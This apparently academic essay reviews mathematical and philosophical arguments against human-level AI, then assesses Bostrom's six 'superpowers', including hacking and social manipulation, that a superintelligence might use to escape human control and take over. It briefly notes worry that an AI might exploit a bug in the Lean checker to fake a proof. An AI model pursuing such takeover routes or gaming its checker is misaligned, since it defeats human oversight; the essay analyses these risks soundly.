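The best-known mathematical argument against machine minds comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, and it concerns proof rather than skill. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains that arguments of this type try to show that people can find such a statement, while a machine bound by the system cannot. If Lucas and Penrose were right, no machine could match an ideal mathematician in every respect. But a nurse who recognises an infection does not derive her judgement from axioms, and she is sometimes wrong. Turing, quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), objected that this kind of argument assumes a machine that makes no errors, which is "not a requirement for intelligence".

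### Is the brain too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe is a scientist who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their book first came out in 2022, and Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, divided its argument into eight steps. They come down to this:

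1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict what it will do.
3. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require such a model.
4. Therefore nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence, let alone a superintelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the seven features they have in mind. For example, the parts of a complex system come and go, a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

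A newer paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), relies mainly on another of these features, non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic if following one case for a long time gives a different average from looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across many gamblers, the average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a single gambler who wins and loses equally often has an average factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95, a loss of about 5% a round. After ten wins and ten losses, her £100 has become about £35, although the average over all possible gamblers after 20 rounds is about £265.

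Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning relies on the future resembling the training examples, and that a non-ergodic world does not guarantee this. They are right that there is no guarantee, but a non-ergodic process can still be easy to model. For example, a few lines of code can reproduce the gamble.

Non-ergodicity also does not mean that the future will differ from the past. Suppose someone chooses at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, then tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads will be either 90% or 10%, while the average over both coins is 50%. Yet a program given the results of the first hundred tosses could predict the rest about as well as anyone could. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gambling example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, some feature other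 than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

They also concede that a complex system's behaviour may be computable once someone knows its equations and starting state, which brings them close to Dreyfus's position in 1965. But they claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state of a brain, which has an enormous number of particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings.

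This makes the argument depend on what people can find out. Rapaport had already objected that Landgrebe and Smith confuse having no method with there being no possible method. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no method is possible. For example, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that they mean this type of impossibility, but Rapaport finds no such proof there. They appeal partly to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out new mathematics that might help.

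Saba (2022), reviewing the book under the same title, calls it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, but replies that "never" is a very long time. Saba also points out that people can build systems they cannot model. No general method can predict what every program that rewrites itself as it runs will do, but an ordinary computer can still run such programs. Engineers also train neural networks without being able to say in advance everything the networks will learn.

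The claim that a machine would have to emulate the brain is also doubtful. Rapaport says that most AI researchers want a system that does what intelligent people do, by whatever process. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high, for instance when they ask for self-driving cars that are as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. He also says that an intelligent agent may need an incomplete model of the world, because an agent that took account of everything would be unable to act.

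In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that general intelligence requires the ability to converse as people do, and that no program can reproduce this behaviour because there can be no mathematical model of it. Language models now hold long conversations on subjects that nobody prepared them for, so either they are good enough mathematical models of dialogue or a program can converse without one. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith described language models as partial models, and gave mostly correct syntax as an example of what they capture. But a language model that helps someone find a fault in a program has got more than the syntax right.

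Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the tests on which language models do well. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the test's solutions from memory. They accept that bad tests do not prove their claim, but predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests whose material is absent from their training data. AI systems have already proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can cope with some new material. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the rules of mathematics stay fixed, whereas a hospital ward changes while a machine is working in it.

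Mathematics does not prove that machines will succeed either. Some defenders of AI cite a theorem that a neural network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs to any desired accuracy. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem shows that suitable connection strengths exist but not that training will find them.

Fjelland is more sympathetic in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world* (2024). He places Landgrebe and Smith in the same tradition as Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus, and thinks they show that Dreyfus was basically right. He repeats their example of judging how long to pause in a conversation, which depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, and even on whether the other person has just looked at their phone. The example shows how much context a small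 judgement can involve, but it doesn't show that a program could never learn to make that judgement from recordings.

Fjelland nevertheless rejects the claim in the book's title. He argues that machines without general intelligence could still come to "rule" in a loose sense, because people rely on them and lose their own skills. In 1995, for example, a cruise ship ran onto a sandbank after its satellite antenna slipped out of position. The ship had been off course for thirty hours, but the crew trusted the equipment and did not notice.

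### One storm and storms in general

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that a machine can at best emulate part of the mind, as a weather forecast emulates part of the weather. The weather is a good test of their argument because it is a complex system that people have been modelling for decades.

It is hard to predict a particular storm because small errors grow. If a starting error *E*₀ doubles every *d* days, the error after *t* days is

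*E* = *E*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

For example, if a starting error of 0.1°C doubles every two days, the forecast is wrong by about 3°C after ten days and 13°C after two weeks. (In reality, the growth slows once the forecast is no better than a guess.) Halving the starting error delays these errors by only two days, so nobody can say today where a particular storm will be in two months.

But a weather program can run for two simulated months and still produce a realistic storm, with winds that circle the right way and weaken over land, even though the storm will not match any that actually arrives. Simon distinguishes predicting where one hurricane will land from modelling hurricanes in general. He argues that a machine with human-level intelligence only has to be a new example of an intelligent system, so it does not need to predict what a particular nurse will say at a given moment.

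Nobody has equations for judgement, as physicists do for moving air, but a program can sometimes learn a complex system's behaviour without equations. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a neural network that had learned to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records, without the equations of physics written into it. It was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of the measures they compared.

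Rapaport argues that when a process consists of handling information, an emulation of it can be the real thing. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. This is his reply to the objection that a simulated mind would not really think, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Even if a simulated brain understood nothing, its correct warning about a sick infant would be as useful as the same warning from a real brain.

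Landgrebe and Smith have also argued that people cope with complex surroundings, and that a machine could do so only with models that nobody can build. Simon thinks this argument uses "cope" in two senses. People cannot cope with a hurricane if that means predicting it accurately. They can if it means something like leaving in time, but that requires only rough forecasts, and computer models already provide the best ones.

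Simon also considers whether intelligence depends on the brain's complexity itself. He doubts it, but adds that computers can run complex systems too. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off produce elaborate patterns. Neural networks in training are non-ergodic as well, because they can get stuck in different places. Simon accepts that nobody has yet shown that a machine can emulate human intelligence in general. Even so, Landgrebe and Smith's argument supports at most the claim that nobody can copy a particular person's brain exactly. It does not show that machines cannot match people's behaviour or outperform them.

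### Uses that nobody could list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology. Their argument is about affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A chair affords sitting, for example, and also standing on to reach a shelf. In outline, they argue:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new affordances.
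2. Nobody can list in advance every use that an object might have.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. Therefore no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Kauffman has often used the example of a screwdriver, which people can use to drive screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, by tying it to a stick, spear fish. Such a list does seem impossible to complete, for much the same reason that Dreyfus thought nobody could list everything that might affect a horse race.

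The weak step is the claim about algorithms. A program does not need a list of possibilities if it has a procedure for generating them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, far more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could ever examine. They include every 100-word description, in that vocabulary, of a way to use a screwdriver, and a language model can produce any of them without storing the list. The difficulty is choosing a good one, and the lack of a complete list does not show that a program cannot learn to do that.

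A program can even find a use for a component that surprises its designers. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program varied circuits made from real transistors and kept those that came closest to producing a regular oscillation. One circuit succeeded by acting as a radio. It picked up signals from nearby computers by using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, a use that nobody had specified to the program.

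Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that Bird and Layzell had supplied the goal. They hold that organisms have goals of their own because organisms have to keep themselves alive, and that an algorithm has none. They may be right about where an organism's goals come from. But their argument is about whether algorithms can match the open-ended behaviour of living things, and a machine that found new ways to achieve goals set by people could still outperform living things at many tasks. Their conclusion also applies only to algorithms, so it leaves open whether some other kind of artificial system could do what organisms do.

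### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove formally that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that the computing time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever complete the computation. The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw on examples of how people behave in different situations.

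Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem and criticises the proof. Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε

Here *s* is a situation, *A*(*s*) is what the program does in it, *B*ₛ is the set of appropriate behaviours, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin ε. This is far below human-level performance, so a proof that even this is intractable would be a powerful result.

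The proof works by showing that a learner able to do this could also solve a problem that mathematicians already consider intractable:

1. Someone has a source of examples, each consisting of a string of 0s and 1s with a label that is either 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which.
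2. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is so hard that an efficient solution would overturn what nearly all experts believe about computation.
3. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learner, she could give it the examples and check whether it found a program that beat guessing. That would solve the problem.
4. Therefore no such learner exists.

Guerzhoy finds the error in the step from human behaviour to arbitrary examples. For the proof to work, the learner must succeed on examples from *any* source, as long as a computer could generate them efficiently. Dr Ingenia's learner only has to succeed on human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learner could do well on such behaviour and still fail on strings in which it could find no pattern.

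He also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark images from light ones.

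According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues consider it significant that their sources of examples are not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently. He replies that this restriction is far too weak, since it still allows sources that routinely produce strings no human would write.

Some human behaviour really is unlearnable, but for people as well as machines. If someone encrypts messages by hand with a secret key, neither a program nor a human colleague could learn to predict the result without the key, so this example does not repair the proof. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for the fact that some learning methods suit some kinds of data, as certain neural networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved human-like behaviour unlearnable, but does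 not claim to have proved that it is learnable.

Even a successful repair of the proof would apply only to machines trained to match people using examples of what people do. It would not apply to a simulated brain, or to a program that learns without human examples, such as AlphaZero.

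## Could a machine surpass people without judging as they do?

AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player while examining far more positions than a person could, so it did not choose its moves quite as people do. But chess has rules that determine who has won, and superhuman performance could still require human-like judgement in work such as medicine, mathematics or military command.

### Objections about behaviour and objections about minds

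In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated two kinds of objection to human-level AI. Some critics deny that a computer could behave as intelligently as a person. Chalmers puts Dreyfus and Penrose in this group, although Dreyfus accepted that simulating a brain was possible in principle. Other critics, such as John Searle and Ned Block, accept that a machine might behave just like a person but deny that it would therefore have a mind.

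In his Chinese room argument of 1980, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters that form excellent answers. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running the same rules would not understand Chinese either, because it too would only be matching shapes. Some critics reply that the man, the rulebook and the room might together understand Chinese even though the man does not.

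Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each reply as it is needed. He thought the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it would talk like a person.

Both arguments start from the premise that the machine succeeds, so neither identifies a task at which it fails. Chalmers sets such objections aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone. He writes that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

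A critic can also argue that a lack of understanding will cause mistakes. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop cites an experiment in which an image network mislabelled a picture after changes too slight for people to notice. This objection is about behaviour, so tests can count for or against it. Searle's Chinese room does not support it, because he assumed that the room's answers were good.

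Chalmers answers the objections about behaviour by pointing out that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but these are still physical, so engineers might build a device that uses them. Chalmers considers the most important remaining possibility to be that some non-mechanical process, which nobody could emulate, affects how people behave, but he sees little evidence for it.

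He also notes that emulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent. Emulation is the method that best preserves human judgement, but a perfect copy of a good nurse would be exactly as good as she is. Many copies could work at once, perhaps at high speed. To get much further ahead of people, though, engineers would need something they could keep improving, such as a learning procedure.

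### Formulas against clinicians

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared skilled judgement with a very different method, prediction by formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which experts and formulas made the same predictions about people's health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

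Some of these formulas were very simple. In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested ways to tell psychosis from the milder disorders that psychiatrists then called neuroses, using patients' scores on a long personality questionnaire. One of the best rules needed only five of its scales:

total = L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The rule adds a patient's scores on the L, Pa and Sc scales, subtracts the scores on Hy and Pt, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more. L measures a tendency to give too flattering a picture of oneself. Pa and Sc measure signs of paranoia and schizophrenia, and Hy and Pt measure signs of hysteria and of anxious, obsessive thinking. For example, a patient who scores 50 on L, 65 on Pa, 70 on Sc, 60 on Hy and 75 on Pt has a total of 50 + 65 + 70 − 60 − 75 = 50, so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic. Across 861 patients, the rule was right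 about 70% of the time. The 29 psychologists and trainees who judged the same scores averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

Adding and subtracting five numbers involves no background understanding, but Kahneman and Klein give two reasons why formulas can still outperform experts. A formula always gives the same answer from the same facts, which people do not, and statistics can reveal weak cues that an expert would miss.

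People still wrote the questionnaire, and in many of the studies they also gathered the information. Later research on hiring suggests that people are good at gathering information but worse at combining it. Goldberg also took the patients' official diagnoses as the right answers, so his rule was better than individual clinicians at predicting what psychiatrists would conclude, but not necessarily at recognising illness.

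Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started this line of research, described a case in which an expert should do better than a formula. The formula may predict that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't. The broken leg is like the goldenrod in Dreyfus's horse-race example. Such cases do occur, but less often than experts think. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula alone, because they were wrong to overrule it more often than they were right.

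Later reviews have mostly agreed with Grove and colleagues. One review of 67 studies of predictions about mental health found that formulas were 13% more accurate than clinicians in the most rigorous comparisons. These are averages for tasks in which the outcome was known and somebody had already recorded the relevant facts. They show that a method quite unlike expert judgement can outperform it at part of the expert's job, but not that a formula could run a ward.

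### Proofs that people had not found

No formula tells mathematicians where to look for a proof, and many credit their discoveries to intuition. Yet in 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known problems in mathematics. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in May an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

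The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, so the estimate is off by 130. The hypothesis implies that, except for small values of *x*, the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* is always less than

√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, this limit is about 550.

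Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two tools confirmed that he had proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent programs checked the steps. Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he wrote one of these programs when people had begun to worry that an AI might exploit a bug in Lean instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an AI try this unless asked to.

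Did Claude need intuition? *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which suggests that Claude did more than fill in routine steps. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked on a simpler problem, and guided the search to a similar setting. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. When the argument needed a chain of transformations to deal with a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". For a sum of length one million, that chain would have a thousand links.

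In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Claude seems to have had intuition in the sense of finding a promising idea that nobody had spelled out. The proof is not evidence either way about whether Claude had intuition in the sense of experiencing a solution coming to mind. Bernard Williams doubted in 1973 that a chess program would need such an experience to play well, and it is just as doubtful that Claude needed one to find the proof.

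It helps that a computer can check the answers, because a model can then try a bold idea, find out whether it works and try again without waiting for anyone's opinion. But a checker can only accept or reject what it receives. With just ten options for each line, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of 100 lines, far more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could examine. Alpöge's proof is 170,000 times that length, so Claude must have been very selective about what to try.

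Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That is plausible for finding proofs, but mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking. Kai Williams suggests that these abilities may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is consistent with the models' weaker results on Epoch's tasks, many of which gave them no score to aim for.

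De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should contain ideas that people can understand and share. They point out that the proofs mathematicians write are full of gaps and rely on the community's background understanding. A formal proof leaves no gaps, but 17 million lines of code are of little use to a human reader. Ordinary prose would not have helped either, since Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

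This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it does not count against a machine's ability to find one. People can also sometimes work out the ideas afterwards. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have already done this for an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

### Reckoning and judgement

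Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that even very impressive computers only reckon, meaning that they manipulate representations without grasping the world those representations are about. For him, judgement is careful thought by someone committed to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. A person with judgement knows that a situation may not be as it appears, or may not fit the categories they are using, and cares enough to find out. Cantwell Smith owed much of this to the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn".

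Cantwell Smith described a good example in 1985. In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had in fact detected the rising moon, which its designers had not allowed for. The system could calculate where the supposed missiles were heading but could not question whether they were missiles, as the officers did.

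Brian Cantwell Smith leaves open whether some artificial system could one day have judgement, but thinks that neither symbolic AI nor deep learning is leading to it. He worries that people will trust reckoning systems with decisions that need judgement, and will come to expect nothing more than reckoning from one another.

If Cantwell Smith is right, machines should fail when they need to notice that their own description of a situation is wrong. Researchers can often score such tasks without relying on anyone's judgement. The 1960 alarm was false because no missiles arrived. Researchers could rate any warning system by its false alarms and missed attacks. A program could also use the officers' evidence, including the news that Khrushchev was in New York. GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake Cantwell Smith would expect when it mistook its own faulty setting for a discovery. But people make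 such mistakes too, and researchers can measure whether newer models make fewer.

Other decisions cannot be scored in this way. If two patients need the last bed in intensive care, survival statistics are relevant, but they don't determine how to weigh the claim of a young parent against that of someone who has waited longer. People have to judge whether the decision was good. A machine might still make it well, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced. They could compare the reasons given for several decisions without knowing which came from a machine.

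A machine trained on people's verdicts may learn only to sound wise to them. If it then disagrees with them, they have no independent way to tell whether it has surpassed them or gone wrong. For decisions that can't be checked independently of human judgement, "superhuman" may not have a clear meaning.

Cantwell Smith could also mean that a machine might make excellent decisions without being committed to them. That is an objection about minds, like Searle's. It may affect whom we should hold responsible for the decisions, but not how good they are.

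### The humanity gap

Bishop accepts that computers will keep getting better at tasks such as playing chess, driving and predicting the weather. But he thinks a "humanity gap" will always separate them from the human mind, and that a person working with a future AI will therefore always be more powerful than the same AI alone.

Two of his three arguments for the gap concern consciousness and understanding. The first is that running a program cannot produce conscious experience. He argues that a program's steps can be matched to the changing states of any object, so if running a program did produce experience, even his cup of tea would be conscious. In the second, he uses the Chinese room to argue that computers lack understanding. Even if both arguments are correct, neither shows that a person's experience and understanding improve a team's results.

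His third argument, which he takes from Penrose, does concern ability. The Riemann proof doesn't refute Penrose, whose argument is about an ideal mathematician. But it makes Penrose's argument a weaker basis for predicting that machines will lag behind in practice, because Claude helped to find, inside a formal system, a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years.

Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, draw a conclusion similar to Bishop's from an episode in astronomy. A gravitational-wave detector at Hanford, in Washington State, picked up what looked like two neutron stars merging. The software reported nothing from the other two detectors, which suggested a fault at Hanford. Reed Essick, one of the scientists, checked the data from the detector in Louisiana and found the signal, which the software had discarded because of a glitch. The merger was in the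 blind spot of the third detector, in Italy.

The astronomers needed Essick because their software at the time did not re-examine discarded data when another detector reported a strong signal. Someone could program it to do that.

The mathematical results of 2026 are mixed evidence for a lasting human advantage. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas Torres notes that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis predicts where certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie there, and in August Anthropic reported that Claude had raised this to 67.2%. According to the software company MindStudio, the employee who prompted Claude was not a mathematician and mostly sent encouragement. So not every new result required expert guidance, though the Riemann proof may have.

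In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on whether people and AI do better together than alone. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better. The systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, so AI is probably better than people at more tasks now.

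A well-run team of a person and a machine should do at least as well as the machine alone, because the person can always accept the machine's answer. To do better, the person has to know when to overrule it, and the clinicians who overruled formulas mostly did not know when to do so.

Bishop's most concrete example of a task machines may be unable to do comes from a Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. In it, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The report argues that a human soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, while a machine might see only two armed people and a third running towards it. People can establish afterwards whether the guns were toys, so researchers could test soldiers and machines on recordings of similar scenes.

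Bishop also doubts that a machine could judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military purpose. No later discovery settles that question the way finding a toy gun settles whether someone was armed. People may have good reason to keep such decisions for themselves, but perhaps because they can hold one another responsible rather than because anyone has shown that they decide better.

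## Which powers attributed to a superintelligence would the limits affect?

Suppose Dreyfus was partly right, and machines never acquire some of the skills that people learn through their bodies or by living among others. A machine might still be very powerful, depending on the task and which skills it lacked.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every area, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open what it was made of and whether it was conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*, defines it by "cognitive performance" far above that of humans in virtually all domains of interest.

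Neither definition mentions bodily skill, so a machine that couldn't fasten a button might satisfy both. A machine without skilled judgement would probably fail the 1998 definition, because general wisdom seems to depend on such judgement. It would still have a great deal of power if it surpassed everyone at science and finance, even if it gave terrible advice to the bereaved.

### Six superpowers

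In the 2014 book, Bostrom gave the name "superpowers" to six abilities that would be especially useful to a machine trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The table lists the six, with an estimate of how much each depends on skills that machines might never acquire.

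| Power | What it would be for | Bodily or tacit skill involved | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Getting better at everything else | Choosing research problems; making chips | Small for software, larger for hardware |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Judging unfamiliar people and situations | Uncertain, possibly large |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Reading people, sometimes face to face | Small in writing, larger in person |
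| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power; escaping human control | Very little | Small |
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance or space transport | Laboratory and workshop skills | Large, unless people or robots do the physical work |
| Economic productivity | Making money | Varies by industry | Small in software, large in construction or nursing |

Hacking depends least on a body, because the target is a computer. A program can usually detect quickly whether an attempt has worked, so it gets feedback that makes a skill learnable. The main exception is a computer with no network connection, which somebody has to reach in person.

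Research on AI software also takes place on computers. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, although people had selected the problems and set up the scoring. Better chips, however, come from factories where skilled technicians maintain delicate equipment. If machines could not learn the technicians' skills, a self-improving machine would have to rely on people for new hardware or get more out of the chips it had.

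Much persuasion needs only words. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people held ten-minute online debates with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where the two sides weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts it did about as well as people did. Nothing in the result suggests that a persuader needs a body, although a short debate between strangers is very different from gaining someone's trust over several years, and even more different from persuading whole governments.

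Strategy is the hardest power to assess. A general or diplomat often has to respond to a situation unlike any before it, and may never learn whether another choice would have been better. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition are therefore largely missing, which handicaps people and would also handicap a machine. The experts in Tetlock's study forecast long-term political events no better than newspaper readers, so a machine might not need very good judgement to outdo its human opponents.

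A machine could also use its strength in one area to make up for weakness in another, such as by using money from software to pay for a laboratory. But people might intervene. When the reading group discussed a program that wins a large share of the world's wealth by trading, one member said that people would shut the stock markets before they let a single trader dominate them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave human beings control over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but no civilisation, and a superintelligence might compare with people in the same way. Davis's argument is a good reason not to infer power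 from intelligence alone, but it is weaker against Bostrom's list of particular abilities, such as hacking, whose effects people can examine one at a time.

### Skills missing from scientific papers

Tacit skill seems most likely to hold a machine back in technology research. In the early 1970s Harry Collins interviewed physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, which works by passing an electric discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and physicists elsewhere could read about it in journals. Collins found no one who had built a working laser from published papers alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with someone who had already made one work, and some physicists who had such contact still failed.

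Part of the explanation was that the wire connecting one of the electrodes to the capacitor, which stores the charge, had to be short. Some physicists had copied an arrangement that kept it short without realising that this mattered. Others put the heavy capacitor somewhere more convenient and used a longer wire, and their lasers did not work. The physicists who wrote the papers left this out because they did not know it was important.

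Physicists could write this knowledge down once they understood the problem. But a machine that had read every paper available in 1972 would still have lacked it. The machine would have needed to work out the effect of the wire from electrical theory, ask someone with a working laser, or build several lasers and compare them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. Four of the 77 with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not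 statistically significant.

Pooling the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that participants with a language model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The models may have helped a little, but they did not quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, which fits the view that some laboratory skill is hard to pass on in words. However, the models are now more than a year old. The trial also measured how much they helped novices, and a machine could look for people who already had the skills to do the laboratory work.

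### How much one slow step matters

Bostrom suggested that to a very fast mind, events in the outside world would seem to happen in slow motion. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks was unimpressed, remarking in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) that with such a mind he could calculate statistics about the names in a telephone directory as he flipped through it, but his hands would still turn the pages at normal speed.

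A simple formula gives the size of the problem. If a share *f* of a project has to run at human speed and the rest runs *s* times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

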